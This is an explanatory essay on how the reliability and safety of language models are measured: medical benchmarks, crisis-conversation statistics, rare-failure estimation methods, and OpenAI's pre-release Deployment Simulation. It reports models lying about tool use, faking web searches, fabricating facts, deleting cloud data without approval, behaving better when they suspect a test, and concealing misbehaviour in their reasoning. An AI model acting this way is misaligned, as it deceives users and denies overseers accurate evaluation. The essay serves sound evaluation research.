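A single answer per question does not show how much a model's advice varies, so OpenAI's HealthBench includes a score called worst-at-k. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum, and OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60.

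Worst-at-k takes three steps:

1. Sample k answers to the same question.
2. Score them and keep the lowest score.
3. Average the lowest scores over all questions.

Two hypothetical models each have a mean score of 0.60. The steady model scores 0.60 every time. The erratic model scores 0.65 on 90% of its answers to any question and 0.15 on the other 10%. All k of its answers score 0.65 with probability 0.9^k, so its worst-at-k score is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.9^k. The table also includes a third model, which always scores 0.15 on the same tenth of the questions and 0.65 on the rest.

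| Model | Mean (k = 1) | Worst-at-4 | Worst-at-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Always bad on the same questions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Worst-at-k exposes the erratic model but not the third one, whose bad answers are just as common but completely predictable. A small drop from the mean is therefore evidence that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still give bad advice on some questions every time.

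TechRound reports that when OpenAI sampled 16 answers, the worst score could be a third lower than the average. For a model with an average of 0.60, that would be 0.40. Later tests have adopted this worst-score measure, including *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), which samples ten answers to each of 60 cases.

Comparisons of newer models do not always measure consistency. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The top five scored between 0.610 and 0.627 and were statistically tied. Each model answered each question only once, so the results do not show whether newer models have become more consistent. They do show that refusing to answer can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or a clinician's patient,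 and scored near or below zero on them.

Math results in *CARM* (2026) give some idea of what causes the drop. One model solved 70.4% of competition problems on average, but only 44.4% when all 16 sampled answers had to be right. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, the second figure would have been about 0.4%, so the model evidently solved many problems almost every time and others almost never.

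Worst-at-k also barely reflects very rare errors. If one answer in 100,000 is disastrous and scores 0 instead of 0.60, worst-at-16 falls by only about 0.0001. The benchmark limits how much one answer can lower the score, however harmful that answer would be.

Grading errors affect the score too. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the same answers to 500 HealthBench questions scored 0.247 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 0.420 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Random errors are a particular problem for worst-at-k, because the lowest of 16 scores tends to be one that the grader marked too harshly. If all 16 answers were equally good and the grading error had a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score would average about 0.09 below the true score.

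### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of a crisis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives ChatGPT's audience at the time as 800 million people a week. Based on that figure, the shares convert to numbers of people as follows.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
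|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their sizes cannot be added. The figures count conversations with possible signs of distress, not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI also says its detection system must allow false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, which may inflate these estimates.

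OpenAI reported testing an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models fell short.

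OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic, so the remaining 8% does not imply that about 45,000 of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania get a bad response each week. Suppose the model fails in 8% of hard conversations and 0.1% of easier ones. With the same 8% test result, the overall failure rate is about 0.18% if 1% of real crisis conversations are as hard as the test, and about 4% if half of them are. Medical testers can reweight an enriched test set because they know how common each group is, but nobody has published the corresponding shares for these conversations.

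The true failure rate could also be higher than the test suggests in some situations, because a test built from an old model's failures may leave out weaknesses that appeared only in the new one. Some failures to comply are more harmful than others, since a clumsy reply and encouragement to commit suicide can both break the guidelines.

OpenAI also had clinicians compare answers. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each labelled a fifth of the answers undesirable at random would agree 68% of the time, so these ratings are an unreliable basis for measuring a failure rate of a few percent.

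OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in actual use had fallen by 65% to 80%, without giving the rate before or after. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) likewise reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but gives neither rate. That fall would leave 290,000 flagged responses in every billion if the earlier rate was one in 1,000, but only 290 if it was one in a million. Developers can find a new model's rate before release by replaying real conversations with it.

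OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users act adversarially over a conversation. Such tests can reveal failures that develop over several messages, but their results also depend on which difficult cases people or programs choose.

### Combining severity with frequency

A tester who has counted a model's errors and graded their severity still needs a rule for deciding which model to release. The table shows three hypothetical chatbots, each tested on 10,000 independent conversations drawn at random from those it will have in use. The weighted totals use NOHARM's weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm.

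| Chatbot | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 15 | 880 |
| C | 300 | 30 | 4 | 636 |

A weighted average ranks C first, then B, then A. The main argument for using a weighted average is that it estimates expected loss if the weights match the actual harm from each type of error. It also lets a tester compare models that make different kinds of error, and it can count harm from omissions as well as from bad advice.

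However, the weights are hard to justify. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of models. That is a sensible reason for a leaderboard, but it does not show that one severe injury is as bad as 24 mild ones. If the severe weight were above 32, A would beat B, and if it were above 115, A would also beat C. A severe class that includes death could easily justify a weight that high.

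A single score can also hide large differences in safety. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8, but 27.0% of Claude's answers and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's contained an unsafe recommendation or omission.

With a separate limit for each level of severity, fewer mild errors cannot offset severe ones. Suppose a hospital requires 95% confidence that mild harm occurs in at most 10% of conversations, moderate harm in at most 1% and severe harm in at most 0.1%. Models A and C pass, while B fails on severe harm. C passes narrowly, since its four severe errors give an upper bound of 0.092% on its severe-harm rate.

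Reporting results for each level of severity can also show differences that an average would hide. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether models repeat harmful suggestions from a clinician. One version of GPT-5 repeated 59.3% of the suggestions graded as mild and 25.9% of those that could cause death. The decline with severity is encouraging, but a hospital would probably find a 25.9% rate for potentially fatal suggestions unacceptable on its own.

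Setting the limits takes as much judgement as setting the weights, and the results depend heavily on where the borders between classes fall. If reviewers moved one of C's moderate errors into the severe class, the upper bound on its severe error rate would rise to 0.105% and C would fail. More classes also mean more chances to reject a good model. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing them all. Limits that cover only bad advice also favour models that withhold advice, even though the model that did nothing had the highest rate of severe harm in NOHARM.

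Under the third rule, no failure in the worst class is acceptable, so only A passes. The rule has obvious moral appeal when the failure is encouraging a suicidal person to die. It also avoids putting a numerical value on a death and gives developers a reason to investigate every such failure.

But no test can show that a model's severe error rate is zero. By the rule of three, A could still make up to 360 severe errors a week if 1.2 million people each had one such conversation with it. Lowering that limit to one a week would take 3.6 million test conversations without a severe error. A zero-error rule also gives developers a reason to run small tests, because a model that fails once in 100 conversations has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100. If severe omissions count, every model and every doctor would probably fail a long enough test. In the first version of NOHARM, the best model scored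 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians working without AI, so rejecting every imperfect model could leave patients with worse advice.

Separate limits seem the best basis for a release decision, with severe omissions counted and the test size fixed in advance. A weighted average can then help choose between the models that pass. Zero tolerance is more practical for a failure that testers have already found, because they can test the new version on the same conversation many times.

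## Measuring failure rates near zero in language models

Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable. For a language model, that means at most one failure in 100,000 answers. A tester who samples at random needs about 100 failures to estimate a rate to within 10%, which requires about 10 million answers at this failure rate. In 2026, several research groups tried to estimate such low rates from far fewer answers, mostly through importance sampling.

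### Errors that cluster on particular values

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for a quicker way to measure very low failure rates, using school arithmetic. They turned nine problems like those in GSM8K into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 variants of each. A formula gives the correct answer to every variant, which avoids most of the labelling and grading errors that would otherwise obscure such a low failure rate.

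The study tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort. Each model answered a variant several times, and its most common answer counted as final. This majority vote removes most random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly.

Those mistakes clustered on a few values. In a template about juggling balls, one fraction had 31 possible values, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when it was 2/7, which makes variants with that fraction about 140 times as likely to fail as the others. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water part of the ratio was 1, because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons.

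### The cross-entropy method

A tester does not know in advance that 2/7 is the problem. Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which builds a proposal distribution in rounds:

1. Start with a proposal that draws every value of every variable equally often.
2. Draw a batch of variants, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each variable, calculate what share of the failures had each value. Weight each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal.
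4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way toward those shares. If the batch had no failures, leave the proposal as it is.
5. Repeat for ten rounds.
6. Draw test cases from the final proposal and reweight the failures to estimate the true rate.

In the juggling template, the fraction 2/7 starts with 3.2% of the draws. If it accounts for 82% of the failures, its share of the draws rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten. Without the weights in step 3, a value the proposal already favoured would seem to cause more and more of the failures because it came up more often.

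Before the last step, Kim and colleagues guard against missed failures by drawing 10%, 30% or 50% of the samples from the original distribution, a method called a defensive mixture. With a 10% share, no failure can have a weight above 10 in the estimate.

The method learns each variable separately, which wastes some runs but doesn't bias the estimate. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and 40 × 17, the proposal will also favour 35 × 17 and 40 × 43, even if the model always gets those right.

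### How much testing it saves

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on a template about fruit harvests with 16 votes per variant. That case was unusually favourable. The published measures of clustering imply that at least 98% of the failures had the same field size and at least 98% the same yield. That combination makes up one in 540 of the possible pairs.

The next-largest saving was 17-fold. The median saving (with 10% of draws from the original distribution) was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template with results at the highest number of votes, and there was no saving for one combination. Savings were smallest where failures were common and spread out. They grew with the number of votes; for Qwen on one template, they rose from 3.7-fold with four votes to 16-fold with sixteen. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for single answers without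 a vote, which are what users usually get.

These savings are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of many settings. Kim and colleagues considered only settings whose confidence intervals contained a reference failure rate about as often as they should. A tester with a new model has no reference rate, so can't screen settings this way.

The results distinguish between models that an ordinary benchmark could not tell apart. On a template about fish, with 16 votes, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. On 1,000 random variants, each model would make less than one error on average, so their scores would give almost no evidence of which was most reliable.

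None of these rates is as low as five nines, or 1 failure in 100,000. The lowest nonzero rate in the study is 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times higher. Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because no failures were observed in them, and those are the combinations most likely to reach five nines. The method needs at least one failure before it can adjust the proposal. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 variants have a 37% chance of producing no failures, which would leave the proposal unchanged.

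For the excluded combinations, the study gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, calculated as if it had run a million independent tests. But to save computing time, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers per variant and drew from them repeatedly, so the million draws are not independent tests. If each of the 100,000 variants counted as one test, the bound would be ten times as high.

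### Random failures and the square root

Kim and colleagues define the ideal proposal distribution as one that draws each input in proportion to its frequency times its failure probability. The best proposal for the simulated driving and humanoid agents used the square root of the failure probability instead. The two rules agree when every input either always fails or never does, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots. They differ when an input fails only some of the time, which can happen with a language model even after a vote.

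Suppose a model fails a quarter of the time on 1% of inputs and once in 10,000 times on the other 99%. The table shows how much testing each proposal would save for the same standard error.

| Proposal | Share of runs on the risky 1% | Saving over random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency × failure probability | 96% | none |
| The same, with 10% ordinary cases mixed in | 87% | 3.4-fold |
| The same, with 50% ordinary cases mixed in | 49% | 11-fold |
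| Frequency × square root of failure probability | 34% | 12-fold |

The first proposal leaves only 4% of the runs for the safer inputs, so a single failure there counts as 26 failures and raises the estimate sharply. More generally, the first proposal never does better than random sampling if every input has some chance of failing.

The loss in the actual study is probably much smaller, because voting pushes most failure probabilities toward 0 or 1, and the slow updates and defensive mixing keep the proposal far from its stated ideal.

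### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000, or once in 10,000 answers on every prompt. Testers find the first kind of failure by trying more prompts and the second by running the same prompt many times.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reports an experiment in which Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5,694 safety-test prompts, first five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer when each was run 150 times.

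Some of the additional prompts may be false alarms. An automated judge labelled the answers and agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of safe answers would still have a 53% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe answers to the same prompt.

In their work on low-probability estimation, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimate how often a random input makes a language model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word). The model always chooses its most likely next token, so its output depends only on the input. The rates they estimate range from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

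One way to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare token is to search for inputs that trigger it, then reweight them to correct for the search. For the rarest tokens, this often finds no such inputs and gives an estimate of zero. Another way uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads an input. It splits each input's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

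### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

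Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a proposal model, an altered version of the original that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. This method doesn't need the square root, because the test samples the answers themselves and the judge gives each one a fixed verdict.

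For most requests, 1,000 answers from the proposal model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original model. Angell and colleagues estimated that using the proposal model reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers.

The estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The estimate also depends on the judge, because its false alarms count as harmful answers.

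Long answers make the reweighting unreliable, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal model makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the original model does, the answer's weight is about 38,000. A test will usually miss such an answer, and the estimate will then be too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates the probability of a rare event by training a proposal model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 16. An event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million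 could therefore be estimated at 1 in 6 million or 1 in 1.6 billion. An estimate this precise can rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 but is too rough for choosing between two similar models.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score that shows how close each case came to failing. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising score levels, with failure as the last, then:

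P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(failure given the level before)

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the example of a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, with 20,000 cases at each level. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random cases, score them and keep the top 10%. The lowest score among these 2,000 becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 20,000 again. Change each copy slightly and reject any change that takes it below the level.
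3. Score the new cases, keep the top 10% and repeat.
4. When the next level would lie beyond the failure threshold, count the failures instead.

If four levels each keep a tenth of the cases and 1,800 of the last 20,000 fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.09, or 9 in a million. This takes about 100,000 cases, while random sampling would need about 10 million to estimate the rate with a 10% error. The error would be about 5% if the cases at each level were independent, but in practice it is larger because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

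It is hard to score how close a language model came to failing. Distance shows how close two aircraft came to colliding, but there is no obvious measure of how close a polite refusal came to being a dangerous answer. If some failures develop from cases that score low at first, the early rounds discard those cases, and the final estimate is too low.

Wang and colleagues derived a score from the internal representations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They used it to estimate how often a population of users, a small share of them attackers, would get a model to break its safety rules. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also need a score, but their method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* has no fixed levels. They took a story from a very small model, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change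 with a bias toward unusual text. Their scores, such as a standard readability formula, are easy to calculate but unrelated to harm.

### Scoring the estimates

The usual ways to score these methods' errors work badly when failure rates are near zero. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Under squared error, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is 81 times as bad as an estimate of zero, so a method that finds no failures scores better than one that overestimates the rate tenfold. Comparing the logarithms of the rates instead fixes this but makes the penalty for an estimate of zero infinite.

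In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a penalty that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is the integral from q to p of

(t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. A further weight gives a tenfold error about the same penalty whether the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The tester chooses α, which sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The table gives the weighted penalties without ε.

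| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

Underestimates and overestimates of a failure rate deserve different penalties because they lead to different mistakes. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that fails far more often than its acceptance criterion allows. An overestimate may delay the release of a safe model or lead auditors to investigate a minor problem, which is usually less harmful, though in medicine a delay can also harm patients.

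Parulekar and Liu adapted multilevel splitting to work on a model's activations and compared it with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on three tiny models. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting did better on two models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily (α = 2), recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

That result is a weak reason to prefer recombination for a safety decision. Nobody chose the size of its bias, which may differ in another model. A less biased estimate with an upper confidence bound would make the safety margin explicit, although the bound would cover only random error. Splitting on activations has its own biases, since it relies on a fitted distribution of activations and can produce combinations that no real text would cause.

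### Checks against brute-force counts

The most direct way to check an estimate is to sample the original model until enough failures appear. The studies differ greatly in how much of this sampling they could do.

| Work | Rarest case | What the estimate was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.7 in 10,000 | A billion draws from stored answers |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers to each request |
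| Wang and colleagues | Attackers as 1 in 1,000 users | Finite samples, uncertain by about 28% either way |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | Wu and Hilton's counts from 4.3 billion inputs |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | 1 in a billion | Independently estimated probabilities |
| Dorman and colleagues | Far tail of the scores | Direct sampling, which does not reach the far tail |

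When failures are rare, even a large sample contains few of them. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 answers contain one on average, and 37% of samples that size contain none. Angell and colleagues' estimates are therefore well supported for more common failures but poorly supported at or below that rate. At 1 in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs produce about four hits, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6% on language models, but the reference values are so uncertain that their method could easily be less accurate than that.

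Dorman and colleagues' estimates for the rarest text remain unchecked. Researchers who developed a competing method, Iterative Unalignment, tried the Dorman approach on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, and it produced none of them.

The checks at one in a billion used events that a program can verify, such as the choice of a particular token, in models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. For harmful answers to a fixed request, brute-force counts become too sparse at around 1 in 10,000. A developer who estimates a lower rate has to trust that the proposal model's samples include every common way of failing.

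## Replaying real conversations before a model's release

Importance sampling can estimate how often a model fails on a given request, but a developer also needs to know how often users send such requests. A company that already runs a chatbot has a record of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI uses this record to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps, and each addresses a weakness of ordinary test sets:

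1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. Requests then appear about as often as they do in use, whereas a set of difficult prompts greatly over-represents some of them.
2. Have the new model write the next reply. It receives an ordinary conversation instead of an exam question, so it has less reason to suspect a test.
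3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. An ordinary test set covers only the failures its authors thought of.
4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader for each kind of misbehaviour, count the failures and record the rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations. Most test scores make no prediction about use, so later events cannot prove them wrong.

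The sample leaves out ChatGPT's temporary chats, business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not share their data for model improvement. The check after release leaves out the same traffic, so even a perfect forecast would be no evidence about it.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its measured failure rate will be too low, no matter how many cases the test includes. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2. One copy of the model read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. A separate monitor looked for reasoning about grading or oversight.

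| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The judge relied mainly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real conversations often involved users trying out the chatbot or asking for homework help.

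Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test were also rare, at 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation. One reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect it is being tested. The results are good evidence that replayed chats look real, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will miss any suspicion the model does not write down.

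### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to inventing web search results. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released, to test the method.

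For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had already been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but they came too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

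The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One tested the new model on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, then used data from past releases to convert its score into a rate. The other assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its inputs, and correcting them made both comparisons less favourable to the simulation.

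Each one-sided p-value in the table is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation were no better than the simpler method.

| Version of the forecasts | Against difficult prompts | Against the previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

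The only forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either method. In the corrected analysis, the simulation beat difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes. No version of the analysis supported their main hypothesis, that simulation beats assuming the previous model's rates.

### Predicting the direction of change

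In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts. These cases were pooled from three releases, were limited to disallowed content, and included only changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all categories, including deceptive behaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes that large.

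Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and difficult prompts got two right. Three of the six errors from difficult prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7. For smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and difficult prompts in 9, so neither was clearly better than chance.

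Still, the simulation has an advantage when a model passes every difficult prompt. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the estimate based on them was 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

Difficult tests can also give a false alarm. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's August update, says that the share of safe replies in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, though it did not publish the rates.

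### Predicting the rate

The table compares some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with what happened, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
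| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, but some were much worse. One of these was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The forecast was a large drop in this behavior, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

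Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was exact to the published precision, which is a worrying pattern for a release decision.

The previous model's rates were hard to beat as forecasts partly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be.

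The overall comparison also depends mostly on common misbehaviour. It scores each forecast by how unlikely the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right, and the common categories have far more failures. Fabricated facts affected the comparison about 700 times as much as self-harm did. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about rare harms.

Assuming that a new model will have the old model's error rate can never predict that the new model is worse. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. A developer could reasonably investigate such a warning, even though the simulation's forecasts are no more accurate on average than assuming the old rate.

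### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not run the model as ChatGPT does. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)

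The first two rates both come from replays with GPT-5.4, so the first ratio isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The second ratio compares a replay with actual use of the same model, so it isolates the error from the simulated environment. These two effects can offset each other. If changed conversations double a forecast and a poor simulation halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

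The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

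Changes in the conversations also affect misbehaviour rates. While a model was in service, its rates often varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions in that period. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

Replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies and replaces only the last one, so it may miss a new model's tendency to gradually encourage a user's delusions over twenty messages. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but an average over many categories could hide a problem confined to long conversations.

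Developers can measure the full error only after release, but they can check the environment beforehand by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.2 in such a check with GPT-5.5. To forecast changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI then compared simulations of both models so that errors common to both would cancel, though any error that affects only the new model would remain.

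### Simulated tools

Replay is harder for a coding agent, whose next step may depend on hundreds of earlier commands and on files that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

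The imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and picked the one it thought was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator worked without these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart. The simulation can therefore look real to the judge, but a small inaccuracy the judge misses could still change what an agent does.

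OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance.

However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Some of Astra's better behaviour might therefore be a response to the test. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, but does not rule it out, because the system card reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is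 less likely to reveal misbehaviour there.

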